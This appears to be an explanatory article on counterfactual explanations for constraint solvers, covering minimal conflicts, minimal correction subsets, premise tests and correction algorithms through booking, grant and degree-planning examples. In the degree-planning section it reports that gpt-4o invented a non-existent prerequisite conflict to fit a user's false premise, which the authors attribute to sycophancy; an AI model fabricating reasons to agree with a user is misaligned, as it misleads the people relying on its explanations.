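# Counterfactual explanations from constraint solvers: finding the smallest change that makes a refused request succeed, and checking it by solving again

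## Refused requests, constraints and counterfactual explanations

A constraint solver is a program that finds values that satisfy a list of conditions, or the best such values, or proves that none exist. Hospitals use solvers to plan surgery, and relief organisations use them to choose where to put depots. The people affected see only the result, such as a later surgery date than they hoped for or no depot in their region, and may ask why. A counterfactual explanation answers by describing a change in the facts that would have led to a particular different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a region without a depot, where opening one would have been optimal if the region's population had been 5% higher and the transport time to a certain other region 3% shorter.

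A counterfactual explanation is useful only if the change it describes is small and involves facts that could have been different. It must also be true, and anyone with access to the program can test this by running it with the change.

Each condition is a *constraint*. Values that satisfy every constraint form a *feasible* solution, and a set of constraints that no values can satisfy together is *infeasible*. Many problems also have an *objective*, a quantity for the solver to minimize or maximize, such as total cost or total benefit. A feasible solution is *optimal* if no other feasible solution has a better objective value. If several solutions are optimal, the solver returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

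### Two refusals

The first example, BOOKING, concerns a group that wants time on a shared machine. The group asks for:

- (a) a run of at least 6 hours,
- (b) a start no earlier than 9:00,
- (c) a finish by 14:00,
- (d) 40 GB of memory,
- (e) a cost of at most 50 euros.

The machine has 64 GB of memory and is available from 8:00 to 18:00. It can be booked in whole hours, at 10 euros an hour. The request is impossible on price alone, because six hours cost 60 euros.

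In the second example, GRANTS, a fund has 10 units of money to spend on three projects. It funds each project in full or not at all, and chooses the affordable set with the greatest total value.

| Project | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 7 |

The solver returns the plan that funds A and B, which costs exactly 10 and has a value of 15. The people behind project C ask why they got nothing.

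Their question has a *foil*, the outcome the person asked about and did not get. A foil can be partly specified. For project C it is any plan that includes C, and for the BOOKING group it is any booking that satisfies (a) to (e). No such booking exists, but the GRANTS fund can afford a plan that includes C. B and C together cost 9 and have a value of 13. The solver chose another plan because its value was 2 higher.

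The two refusals therefore need different methods. In BOOKING, at least one constraint has to change. Adding or changing an objective would not help, because an objective only ranks feasible solutions and BOOKING has none. In GRANTS, the constraints don't conflict, so a search for conflicting constraints would find nothing. Either the ranking of the plans has to change, or the costs and budget that determine which plans are feasible. The main tool for refusals of this sort is inverse optimization, which looks for the smallest change to a problem's data that makes a given solution optimal.

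Most of the literature addresses only one side of this distinction. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Optimization-Based Decisions in the Context of the GDPR* (2021), Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck assume that at least one feasible foil exists. If none does, they write, no modification can bring it about, and there seems to be no meaningful explanation to give. That is right for the changes they allow, which affect only the objective. But the BOOKING group should still get an explanation, since it could learn a good deal from hearing which of its five demands to reconsider.

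### What an explanation may change

Before looking for a change, someone has to decide which constraints an explanation may relax. These constraints are *changeable*, and the rest are *fixed*. In BOOKING, the five demands are changeable, while the opening hours, the whole-hour rule, the price and the size of the memory are fixed.

Aliu (2025), in *Investigating Explanations of Infeasibility for Test Laboratory Scheduling Problems*, separates changeable constraints from fixed ones in a real counterpart of BOOKING. Industrial test laboratories schedule large numbers of tests, each with its own staff, equipment and deadline, and users who added one demand too many got no schedule and no reason. Aliu built a tool that supplies the reason, and an industrial user already uses it. The changeable constraints include the staff and equipment that a task requires, release dates, deadlines and the order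 of tasks. The rules that every task belongs to exactly one job and that each job lasts for its required duration are fixed, because a schedule that broke them would make no sense. Aliu also notes that if the fixed constraints are infeasible by themselves, the model is wrong, and the explanation helps its developer, not the person who made the request.

Logic does not determine which parts of a problem an explanation may change and which it must hold fixed. Korikov and Beck (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Inverse Constraint Programming*, imagine a client who asks why two orders will not arrive on the days the client wanted. The client can pay to raise the priority of those orders. Other clients' priorities are outside the client's control and possibly confidential, so they allow changes only to the priorities of the orders in the question. The same problem arises in GRANTS. It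 is true that the solver would have funded B and C if project A had been worth only 6, but the people behind C cannot act on that explanation.

### Conflicts and corrections

Explanations of impossible requests mainly use two kinds of set. The first, a *minimal conflict*, is an infeasible set of constraints that becomes feasible if any one member is removed, while the fixed constraints stay in force. In BOOKING, (a) and (e) form a minimal conflict because a run of 6 hours costs 60 euros and the limit is 50, but either demand is easy to meet without the other. Minimality excludes demands such as (d), which plays no part in the conflict.

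A *minimal correction subset* is a set of constraints whose removal restores feasibility, while removing only part of the set does not. One such set in BOOKING consists of (c) and (e). Without them, the group can run from 9:00 to 15:00 for 60 euros. Removing only (e) fails because 6 hours do not fit between 9:00 and 14:00, and removing only (c) fails because the run still costs too much.

A conflict thus explains why a request fails, while a correction gives a way to make it succeed, and it is easy to confuse the two. A group told only that (a) and (e) clash may well offer to pay 60 euros, and will then be refused again. In *Explanation in Constraint Satisfaction*, Gupta, Genc and O'Sullivan give the example of a car buyer with a budget of 3,000 who wants a roof rack, a convertible and a CD player at 500 each, plus leather seats at 2,600. The budget, the roof rack and the seats form a minimal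 conflict, since the two options cost 3,100. Dropping the roof rack doesn't solve the problem, because the convertible and the seats also cost 3,100. Restoring feasibility requires breaking every conflict, including those that nobody has mentioned yet. Senthooran, Klapperstueck and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Centred Feasibility Restoration*, note that removing all the constraints in a correction always restores feasibility, but removing all those in a conflict may not, because another conflict may share no constraints with it.

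Several research communities arrived at these notions separately, and the names vary accordingly.

| Term | Other names |
|---|---|
| Fixed constraints | background, hard or immutable constraints |
| Changeable constraints | foreground, soft, mutable or user constraints |
| Minimal conflict | minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS), minimal unsatisfiable core, irreducible infeasible subsystem or set (IIS) |
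| Minimal correction subset (MCS) | minimal exclusion set, minimal diagnosis, minimal relaxation |

Some of these terms are used inconsistently. Gupta and colleagues use "relaxation" for the constraints that are kept, but Senthooran and colleagues use "minimal relaxation" for those that are given up. Aliu at one point expands MCS as "minimal conflict set" but defines it as a correction. "Soft" can mean a demand that an explanation may relax, as in *Explanation tools*, the documentation for CPMpy, a Python modelling library with ready-made functions for finding both kinds of set. In scheduling, it more often means a preference that a feasible schedule may violate at a penalty.

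### Where the ideas come from

The subject grew partly out of the diagnosis of faulty equipment. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) started from a description of how a device should behave and an observation that contradicts it. He asked which components must be assumed faulty to remove the contradiction. His running example is a full adder, a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, a working adder outputs a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1 (binary 10, or two). The circuit in the example outputs a sum digit of 1 and a carry of 0, so both digits are wrong.

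Assuming that all five gates are faulty would remove the contradiction, but fewer faults are enough. Reiter therefore defined a diagnosis as a *minimal* set of faulty components, and the adder has three diagnoses. The first exclusive-OR gate may be the only faulty one, because an output of 0 instead of 1 from it would make both digits wrong. If that gate works, the second exclusive-OR gate must be faulty, along with either the OR gate or the second AND gate.

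This has the same structure as the BOOKING problem. The circuit description and the observation are the fixed constraints, each assumption that a gate works is a changeable constraint, and a diagnosis is a minimal correction subset. The adder also shows that a minimal correction need not be the smallest. The two-gate diagnoses are minimal because neither gate would suffice alone, but the *smallest correction*, the one with the fewest members or the lowest total weight, is the single exclusive-or gate.

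Reiter proved that a diagnosis exists exactly when the description and the observation are consistent with each other, which formalizes Aliu's remark about fixed constraints. He also proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one member with every conflict, and later algorithms for finding corrections use this result. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson found that Reiter's own algorithm, as he described it, could miss some diagnoses, and they published a corrected version with a proof.

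Researchers in mathematical programming arrived at the same sets while trying to debug their models. A linear program is an optimization problem whose constraints and objective are all linear, and by the early 1990s solving one was often easier than writing it down correctly. *Locating Minimal Infeasible Constraint Sets in Linear Programs* (Chinneck and Dravnieks, 1991) addresses the case where a very large program turns out to be infeasible and the modeller cannot tell which constraints are responsible. It presents a tool that isolates a minimal infeasible set, which gives the modeller a short list to inspect. Commercial solvers now include this feature. SAS's *The Linear Programming Solver* defines an irreducible infeasible set over constraints and variable bounds together, and notes that one problem can contain several. Lam, in *Faster Infeasibility Analysis for Linear Programs*, calls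 finding such a set "the main way to analyze infeasibility". This work is intended for experts repairing a model, which may be why it offers more help with locating a conflict than with telling an outsider what to do about it.

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses how to explain automated decisions under European data protection law. In its example, an applicant who earns £30,000 a year is refused a loan and told that the lender would have offered it if the income had been £45,000. In general, a counterfactual explanation gives the values of the variables that led to a score, and other values that would have led to a different score. The ideal explanation changes the values as little as possible, and so describes what philosophers call the closest possible world in which the decision differs.

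Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what would have to change for a better result next time, without needing to know how the system works inside. They concede that a single counterfactual may be based on a fact that is correct and that the applicant cannot change, even when changing some other fact would also have led to a better result. They therefore suggest offering several different counterfactuals.

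A loan decision of this kind depends on one applicant's data, but a solver often weighs applicants against one another, which makes the counterfactual harder to find. Project C, for example, would have been funded with the same cost and value if A had never applied. Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck extended counterfactual explanations to such decisions. They distinguished the foil from the "counterfactual values", the altered facts under which the foil would have occurred. In their medical example, a patient with an acuity score of 3 has an appointment in three months and asks why it is not next month. The foil is an appointment next month, and the explanation is that an acuity score of 5 would have secured it.

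They also remarked that a minimal conflict could be read as a counterfactual, since at least one of its constraints must be different, but that nobody had clearly developed the connection. Later work has begun to do so. Aliu's tool reports both conflicts and counterfactual changes for impossible schedules, and Engelhardt and colleagues allow changes to the constraints as well as to the objective when the request was possible but another solution scored better.

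A counterfactual explanation, whichever method produces it, is a prediction about what the solver will return for a changed problem. *Re-solving* tests that prediction by running the solver again on the changed problem. For the BOOKING correction, we delete (c) and (e), leave everything else unchanged, and check that the solver returns a booking.

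## Putting the question to the solver and testing its premise

A solver takes constraints as input, so someone has to translate a question such as "why did project C get nothing?" into constraints before the solver can help answer it. The wording of a question often leaves open the foil, which is the alternative the questioner has in mind. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) retells a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, who, when asked why he robbed banks, replied "That's where the money is." His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other things, but not why he robbed anything at all.

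Krarup and colleagues also showed 15 people plans for three planning problems and collected their questions. Of the 168 questions, 151 contrasted something in the plan with an alternative. Most often, people asked why the plan included a certain action at all (75 questions). Another 35 questions were about why it had one action instead of another, and 17 were about why an action was missing. The rest were about order and timing. They sorted the 151 questions into seven forms and worked out how to turn each form into constraints.

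### From a question to constraints

Most questions need only two kinds of constraint, which Georgara, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Sierra (2022), in *Building Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Agent Team Formation*, call enforcement and veto. An enforcement constraint requires something the solution lacks, and a veto constraint forbids something it contains. In their example, a professor uses a program to divide 20 students into teams of four for five projects, and asks why student 15 is on the pathfinder project. The question becomes a veto constraint that forbids this assignment. The program then looks for the best division without it, and the result puts student 15 on another project and moves four other students.

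For GRANTS, let A, B and C each be 1 if the fund pays for that project and 0 if not. Some questions about the plan then translate as follows.

| Question | Added constraints | Best plan that satisfies them |
|---|---|---|
| Why not C? | C = 1 | B and C, value 13 |
| Why A? | A = 0 | B and C, value 13 |
| Why B rather than C? | B = 0 and C = 1 | C alone, value 7 |
| Why both A and B? | A + B ≤ 1 | B and C, value 13 |

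Small differences in wording can change the answer. The people who want C might ask "why B rather than C?" without meaning to exclude B, but the literal translation does exclude it, and the best remaining plan is worth 7 instead of 13. Questions about groups have a similar ambiguity. Forbidding A and B together still allows B and C, while forbidding each of them leaves only C. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, give both translations for the same question about a group of activities, one in a table and the other in the text. It therefore helps to read the constraints back to the person in words before solving.

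BOOKING needs no translation, because the group stated its wishes as constraints in the first place.

### Deciding what may change

Korikov and Beck allowed changes only to what the person asking could control. Khan (2026), in *Why Not?*, does the same for operators of observation satellites who ask why a schedule leaves out an order for an image. Khan's explanations may change only how much cloud cover the operators accept, when ground stations are available, how much storage they hold in reserve, and the priority of the order. Each change takes a different amount of effort. Accepting more cloud takes little, but an extra contact with a ground station requires negotiation with the people who run it.

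Other people's data are harder to handle, because an explanation can reveal them without changing them. The people behind C know that their own project scored 7. If the fund tells them that the best plan with C is worth 13 and includes one other project, they can work out that project's score. *Privacy-Aware Explanations for Team Formation* (Georgara, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Sierra, 2022) proposes an automatic check for such leaks. In its example, a student called Beth asks why Jack is in her team instead of her friend Alex, and the program prepares the answer that a team with Alex would have had less diverse personalities. Before Beth sees this answer, the check estimates what she would infer from it about Jack and Alex. If she would believe a private fact with a probability above a set limit, such as 0.5, the program has to find another explanation or decline to answer. The paper describes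 the design but reports no experiments.

What counts as a rule depends on who is asking, although rules look easier to classify. A student cannot change the semester in which a university offers a course, but the university can, so it might want a different explanation of the same timetable.

### A test with three results

A user who asks "why not C?" assumes that the solver had a reason to prefer something else, and this may be false. Korikov and colleagues assume that a feasible foil exists and that it is not already optimal. Once the constraints are ready, someone has to check both assumptions before starting to explain.

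Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, do so by building what they call the *user-desired satisfiability problem*. It consists of:

- all the constraints of the original problem,
- the query constraints, which are the translation of the question,
- a bound that requires a result at least as good as the original optimum.

If the original problem was to minimize a quantity f, with optimal value f\*, the bound is f(x) ≤ f\*. For a maximization problem, it is f(x) ≥ f\*. The new problem has no objective, so the solver only has to find values that satisfy all the constraints or prove that none exist. If none exist, it also extracts a minimal conflict, using algorithms described in a later section.

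| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| A solution exists | The alternative was equally good, and the question's premise is false |
| No solution, and the conflict contains only query and problem constraints | The request is impossible |
| No solution, and the conflict also contains the bound | The request is possible but worse |

For project C, the constraints are:

- 6A + 4B + 5C ≤ 10 (the budget),
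- C = 1 (the query),
- 9A + 6B + 7C ≥ 15 (the bound).

Paying for C leaves 5 units, which is enough for B but not for A, so no plan with C is worth more than 13. The problem is therefore infeasible, and the conflict needs all three constraints. Without the budget, the fund could pay for everything; without the query, it could fund A and B; and without the bound, it could fund B and C. Since the bound is part of the conflict, the fund can pay for C, but only by accepting a worse plan.

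The solver never found a solution in BOOKING, so there is no optimum to use as a bound, and infeasibility can only mean that the request is impossible. The conflict between (a) and (e) depends on the price per hour, but there is also a conflict among (a), (b) and (c). Lera-Leri and colleagues define an impossible request as one whose conflict includes at least one query constraint and at least one problem constraint. The group's demands about time don't fit that definition because they contradict one another regardless of the machine's rules.

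The premise would be false if the fund had also turned down a project D with the same cost and value as B. A and D together cost 10 and are worth 15, so the test for D has a solution. The only true answer the fund could give the people behind D is that the solver happened to return the plan with B. Korikov and colleagues call such an explanation "unsatisfying", but detecting the tie is still useful, because a fund that knows about it can choose between B and D on better grounds than chance.

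The bound must allow equality. With a strict bound, the test for D would fail and the tie would go undetected. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (2026) is an overview of explanations for answer set programming, a form of logic programming. To answer a different question, why a solution is optimal, it proposes demanding a strictly better result and explaining why that is infeasible.

The bound must also count as changeable, because *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (2025) defines a minimal conflict in a way that excludes fixed constraints. If the bound were fixed, every request that was possible but worse would look impossible.

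Finally, the original solution must be optimal. A solver that runs out of time may return the best plan so far, and the test can then find a better one. Krarup and colleagues note that experts sometimes question a plan because they see how to improve it, and in that case they would be right.

### When the conflict contains the bound

A solver normally returns only one of a problem's minimal conflicts, so the result "possible but worse" can be wrong. Suppose someone asks why the fund did not choose A and C. The two projects cost 11, which is over budget, so the request is impossible, and the conflict between A = 1, C = 1 and the budget proves it. But C = 1, the budget and the bound also form a minimal conflict, as before. If the solver returns that one, the test wrongly classifies the request as possible.

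A conflict without the bound proves that a request is impossible. If the conflict contains the bound, we can test the request by deleting the bound and solving again. The request is possible only if a solution then exists. Lera-Leri and colleagues mention that there may be several conflicts, but discuss only how this affects the length of an explanation.

Other methods avoid the problem by omitting the bound. They add the query constraints to the original problem, optimize again, and compare the new result with the old one. In *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues use this approach to generate a new solution with the missing property. Khan uses it to force the rejected order into the satellite schedule. If the new schedule is feasible, the operator learns which other orders would drop out and how much value the schedule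 would lose. In Khan's test with ten orders, the solver scheduled one. Two others were possible but would have lowered the total value, and seven were impossible. Khan has no separate case for ties, though a loss of zero would reveal one.

Khan's test also shows why the reasons should come from the solver. Three of the seven impossible orders could have used either of two kinds of satellite. One kind had no contact with the only ground station, and the other had only 1.6 GB of free storage for a 1.8 GB image. The solver's conflict contained both facts. A comparison program checked the satellites' passes one at a time and, for all three orders, reported only the missing contact. Its diagnosis was incomplete, although restoring the contact would have been enough to schedule each order.

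### Degree plans and the graph of reasons

In the main example of Lera-Leri and colleagues, a student who wants to become a software engineer receives a computed plan for a six-semester degree that starts in autumn. The plan puts Programming Fundamentals in semester 2, and the student asks why it is not in semester 4. The solver finds that the query conflicts with eight problem constraints even without the bound, so the request is impossible.

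Operating Systems Programming is compulsory, runs only in autumn, and requires either Programming Techniques or Object Oriented Programming. Both run only in spring and require Programming Fundamentals. A student who took Programming Fundamentals in semester 4 could take neither before semester 6, and would then have no semester left for Operating Systems Programming.

Programming Fundamentals can, by contrast, move to semester 3, because Programming Techniques can still follow in semester 4 and Operating Systems Programming in semester 5. The test finds a solution, so a plan with this move is just as good as the original. Lera-Leri and colleagues also put this question to gpt-4o, an OpenAI language model that led a well-known ranking in March 2025. They gave it the plan and the course data, but not the test result. It incorrectly replied that a move to semester 3 "would violate prerequisite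 timing for other subjects".

They attribute the error to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what a user seems to believe. The question implied that there was a reason, and the model produced one. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single question to a model that is now long outdated, and they do not report how often such errors occur. Their own method prevents the language model from making this error. When the test finds a solution, the program tells the student that the alternative is equally good and can show a plan that includes it.

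When the test finds a conflict, a language model puts the reasons into words. To make this easier, Lera-Leri and colleagues arrange the conflict as a *graph of reasons*. Each constraint becomes a node, labelled with a sentence from a template such as "Subject u is compulsory". A line joins two nodes if their constraints share a variable. The graph for semester 4 has nine nodes and 13 lines.

They prove that such a graph is always connected, meaning the lines lead from any reason to any other. Suppose it split into two groups with no variable in common. Each group is only part of a minimal conflict, so some values satisfy it. Since the groups share no variables, the two sets of values could be combined to satisfy every constraint, which contradicts the assumption that the constraints conflict.

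The conflict over time in BOOKING is a small example. Demand (a) concerns only the length of the run and (b) only its start, but (c) limits the sum of the two and so connects them. The proof applies to the whole conflict, including any fixed constraints. If the model treats cost as a separate variable, (a) and (e) have no variable in common, and only the price per hour, a fixed constraint, links them. A program that hid the fixed constraints would show the group two separate reasons and leave out the constraint that makes them clash.

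A conflict that is minimal for the solver's constraints may also stop being minimal when the program combines them into readable rules, as in the semester 4 example. The solver uses a separate inequality for each semester, and the program merges several of these into one rule, such as the rule that Programming Techniques or Object Oriented Programming must come before Operating Systems Programming. Neither prerequisite can be taken before semester 6, the last semester, so the request would fail even if Operating Systems Programming ran in spring. The explanation still lists "runs only in autumn" as one of its eight reasons.

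### How well the explanations came out

Lera-Leri and colleagues tested their method on degree planning and project scheduling. The degree data come from a real course in information and communication technology at Western Sydney University, which has 82 subjects, 16 of them compulsory. They computed a plan for each of 118 jobs and generated 50 questions about each plan, 5,900 in all. For scheduling, they used 1,440 standard test problems with 30, 60 or 90 activities. The aim in each problem is to finish a project as early as possible with limited resources.

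To test whether the graph improves the text, they chose 130 questions, half from each domain, and had gpt-4o write two explanations for each. One prompt contained only the list of reasons, and the other also contained the connections between them. Completeness is the percentage of the reasons that an explanation mentions. The Gunning fog index estimates how many years of formal education a reader needs.

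| Measure (average) | With graph | Without graph |
|---|---|---|
| Degree planning: completeness | 84% | 64% |
| Degree planning: words | 82 | 62 |
| Degree planning: fog index | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| Project scheduling: completeness | 85% | 69% |
| Project scheduling: words | 107 | 85 |
| Project scheduling: fog index | 15.6 | 16.5 |

The gains in completeness are well outside the margins of error of 3 or 4 points. They come from conflicts with five to ten reasons, where the graph raised the share mentioned by about 30%. With fewer than five reasons, the model mentioned all of them even without the graph. Readability improved only for scheduling. A fog index of almost 21 suggests that the degree explanations are hard to read for their intended readers, who are choosing courses for a first degree.

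A complete explanation can still be wrong, because it can mention every reason but connect them incorrectly. Lera-Leri and colleagues write in their abstract that the graph reduces errors, but none of these measures counts errors. A good explanation can even lose points for omitting a superfluous reason. Both prompts contained the solver's conflict, so the comparison shows the value of the graph but not the value of using a solver. The 130 questions exclude every case in which the alternative was equally good, so the experiment did not measure how often a model accepts a false premise. A planned study with students has not yet taken place.

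Speed is less of a concern, at least in these two domains. For most degree plans, solving the problem and finding a conflict each took about a hundredth of a second. For project scheduling, the median time was 31.2 seconds to solve the problem and 3.3 seconds to find a conflict, and more than three quarters of the conflicts took less than a minute to find. Some types of question took much longer than others, and Lera-Leri and colleagues leave the reasons to future work. Their 2025 paper also includes a harder domain, in which an auctioneer chooses the most profitable combination of bids. In one family of auctions with 100 or 200 bids, finding a conflict took 550 seconds on average, about 20 times as long as solving the problem.

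### Reasons without remedies

The method finds conflicts but not corrections. In the terms of *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), its explanations are *attributive* but not *actionable*. The conflict for project C does not show that the best plan with C fell short by 2, or what C's people could do about it.

Lera-Leri and colleagues leave out such figures on purpose because they consider numerical comparisons undesirable in explanations. They cite a review of social science research by the computer scientist Tim Miller for the finding that people care more about causes than about probabilities and statistics. But a margin of 2 points is neither a probability nor a statistic, and an applicant who narrowly missed out would probably want to know it.

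The lack of a remedy matters even when the list of reasons is complete. If the university wanted to let students take Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, running Operating Systems Programming in spring would not be enough, as we saw. Running Programming Techniques in autumn would not be enough by itself either, because students could take it in semester 5 but would then need another autumn semester for Operating Systems Programming. Making both changes would work for these subjects, with Programming Techniques in semester 5 and Operating Systems Programming in semester 6. The list of eight reasons does not show which ones the university would have to change together.

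## Finding the smallest sets of constraints to give up

A minimal correction subset identifies which constraints to give up together so that the request succeeds, which a list of reasons for the refusal does not. A solver can find such a subset without listing the conflicts first.

### The definition and its complement

Let F be the set of fixed constraints and S the set of changeable ones. F is feasible by itself, but F and S together are not. A subset M of S is a minimal correction subset if two conditions hold:

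- F ∪ (S \ M) is feasible, so giving up M is enough.
- F ∪ (S \ M) ∪ {c} is infeasible for every c in M, so no member of M can come back.

The second condition covers putting back only one member at a time. But if putting back any single member makes the constraints infeasible, putting back several does too, because adding constraints to an infeasible set never makes it feasible. Nearly every algorithm for finding corrections relies on this fact.

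The remaining constraints, S \ M, form a *maximal satisfiable subset* (MSS). They are feasible together with F, but adding back any constraint from M would make them infeasible. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014) notes that M is a minimal correction exactly when S \ M is an MSS, so an algorithm that finds one also finds the other.

BOOKING has three minimal corrections:

| Give up | Keep | A booking that then works |
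|---|---|---|
| (a) | (b), (c), (d), (e) | 9:00 to 14:00 for 50 euros |
| (b) and (e) | (a), (c), (d) | 8:00 to 14:00 for 60 euros |
| (c) and (e) | (a), (b), (d) | 9:00 to 15:00 for 60 euros |

Its two minimal conflicts are {a, e}, over the price, and {a, b, c}, over the time. The second is minimal because any two of its three demands are compatible.

### How conflicts and corrections determine each other

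A *hitting set* for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. The minimal corrections are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts, and vice versa. Reiter proved the first relation for diagnoses, and *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021) states both for constraints in general.

To prove this, suppose we give up a set M of constraints. The remaining constraints are infeasible exactly when they contain a minimal conflict, since any infeasible set can be cut down to a minimal one. So they are feasible exactly when M includes at least one constraint from every minimal conflict. The sets whose removal restores feasibility are therefore the hitting sets of the minimal conflicts, and the smallest of them by inclusion are the minimal hitting sets.

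For the other half, let U be any set of changeable constraints. If U is feasible, giving up every constraint outside U restores feasibility, so those constraints contain a minimal correction that shares no constraint with U. Conversely, if U shares no constraint with some minimal correction, then that correction keeps all of U, so U is feasible. Hence U is infeasible exactly when it shares a constraint with every minimal correction, and the minimal sets that do so are the minimal conflicts.

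In BOOKING, (a) is in both minimal conflicts, so giving up (a) alone resolves them. If the group keeps (a), it must give up (e) to resolve {a, e} and either (b) or (c) to resolve {a, b, c}. These options are the three corrections in the table. In general, a constraint belongs to some minimal conflict exactly when it belongs to some minimal correction. Demand (d) belongs to no minimal conflict or correction, so the group can keep its 40 GB whichever correction it chooses.

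A constraint that is impossible to satisfy by itself forms a one-member conflict, so every correction must include it. *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (2026) studies constraints from noisy statistical tests, which may contradict one another. In one small example, the minimal conflicts are {4} and {1, 2, 3}, so the minimal corrections are {1, 4}, {2, 4} and {3, 4}.

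The duality also explains why offering to pay 60 euros does not get the group a booking. Only (a) is in both conflicts, so relaxing any other single demand leaves at least one conflict in place.

A group can relax one demand from each conflict the solver reports until it gets a booking, but it may give up more than it needs to. Suppose it gives up (b), sees the conflict {a, e}, and then gives up (a) as well. It can now book the machine, but giving up (a) alone would have been enough. The group can find unnecessary concessions like this by restoring the demands one at a time and solving again.

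### Building one correction

The simplest algorithm starts from the fixed constraints and tries to add the changeable ones in turn. If the solver finds a solution with the new constraint, the constraint stays. Otherwise it goes into the correction. Two different orders give two different results for BOOKING:

| Call | Order b, c, d, e, a | Order a, b, c, d, e |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep (b) | keep (a) |
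| 2 | keep (c) | keep (b) |
| 3 | keep (d) | give up (c) |
| 4 | keep (e) | keep (d) |
| 5 | give up (a) | give up (e) |
| Result | {a} | {c, e} |

With n changeable constraints, this takes n solver calls. The result is always minimal, because each rejected constraint clashes with constraints the algorithm has already kept. If the group lists its demands from most to least important, the algorithm gives up a demand only when it clashes with more important ones.

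The algorithm can avoid many of these calls. The solver's solutions often satisfy constraints that the algorithm has not reached yet, and the algorithm can add these to the set to keep without testing them. If the first call, on the fixed constraints alone, returns a booking from 9:00 to 14:00 with 40 GB, then (b), (c), (d) and (e) all hold, so only (a) is left to test.

*On Computing Minimal Correction Subsets* (Marques-Silva, Heras and colleagues, 2013) showed that existing algorithms could be too slow in some practical settings, and proposed improvements to them and a new algorithm, CLD. CLD uses the solver to check whether at least one of the remaining constraints can be satisfied together with those already kept. If so, it also keeps the remaining constraints that the solution satisfies, and checks again. If not, the constraints left over are a minimal correction, and the algorithm stops.

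Suppose the first solution is a booking from 8:00 to 14:00 with 40 GB, which satisfies (a), (c) and (d). CLD then asks for a booking that satisfies these three and at least one of (b) and (e). None exists, so this one call establishes the correction {b, e}. Testing (b) and (e) separately would take two calls. In general, if the first solution violates r constraints and the final correction has k members, CLD needs at most r − k + 1 further calls. The "at least one" condition is especially easy to express in propositional logic, where each constraint is a clause (a list of alternatives joined by "or"), because joining several clauses by "or" gives a longer clause.

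The CMP algorithm, from *An Experimentally Efficient Method for (MSS,CoMSS) Partitioning* (Grégoire, Lagniez and Mazure, 2014), works in the opposite direction, dropping constraints from an infeasible set until the rest is feasible. The last constraint dropped must belong to the correction. For BOOKING, dropping (e) leaves {a, b, c, d}, which is still infeasible. Dropping (c) as well makes it feasible, so (c) goes into the correction. The solution found satisfies (a), (b) and (d) but costs 60 euros, so (e) still has to be tested, and it fails.

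In the worst case, CMP needs a number of calls proportional to n², compared with n for the simple method. Grégoire and colleagues still found CMP the fastest in practice when they tested it against five other algorithms on two collections of logical formulas, mostly from solver competitions, allowing 30 minutes per formula. One of the five, FastDiag, repeatedly splits the constraints in half.

| Algorithm | Solved, of 1,343 | Solved, of 295 |
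|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1,287 | 273 |
| FastDiag | 1,287 | 276 |
| FastDiag with improvements | 1,291 | 277 |
| One at a time with improvements | 1,293 | 277 |
| CLD | 1,307 | 279 |
| CMP | 1,327 | 292 |

CMP made far fewer than n calls on every formula it solved. The table also shows that the simplest method finished 96% of the first collection and 93% of the second, so the cleverer algorithms matter mainly for hard cases. A request with a few dozen demands is unlikely to be a hard case.

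Some later algorithms reduce the number of calls in other ways. *Literal-Based MCS Extraction*, by Mencía, Previti and Marques-Silva, describes an algorithm that works with the values of individual variables, so the number of calls is bounded by the number of variables instead of the number of constraints. LOPZ and UBS, two algorithms from 2016, need fewer calls than there are changeable constraints. PySAT, a Python library of logic solvers and tools, includes a program that adds constraints one at a time and also uses CLD's "at least one" question. It can return one correction or list many.

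### Smallest instead of merely minimal

Each of these algorithms returns a minimal correction, meaning one with nothing superfluous in it, but a much smaller correction may exist. Suppose 20 demands are compatible with one another, but each clashes with the same further demand. Giving up that one demand is a minimal correction, and so is giving up the other 20. An algorithm that tries the one demand first will keep it and return the 20.

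Finding a smallest correction is an optimization problem. For BOOKING, let s be the starting hour, h the number of hours and m the memory in GB. Add a variable for each demand, such as y_a, which is 1 if the group gives up (a) and 0 if not. The solver then minimizes y_a + y_b + y_c + y_d + y_e subject to:

- h ≥ 6 − 5y_a
- s ≥ 9 − y_b
- s + h ≤ 14 + 4y_c
- m ≥ 40 − 40y_d
- 10h ≤ 50 + 50y_e

The fixed constraints also apply: s ≥ 8, s + h ≤ 18, h ≥ 1, 0 ≤ m ≤ 64, and s and h are whole numbers. Each multiplier is just large enough to switch its constraint off. For example, setting y_c = 1 changes the third line to s + h ≤ 18, which the opening hours already require. The minimum is 1, with y_a = 1 and the others 0.

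If some demands matter more than others, the solver can minimize the total weight of the demands given up. With weights of 3 for (a), 2 for (b) and 1 for each of the rest, {a} and {b, e} each have a total weight of 3, but {c, e} has a total of only 2. If every weight is positive, the correction with the lowest total weight is also minimal, because removing an unnecessary demand would reduce the total. If a demand has weight zero, the solver may include it unnecessarily, because it adds nothing to the total.

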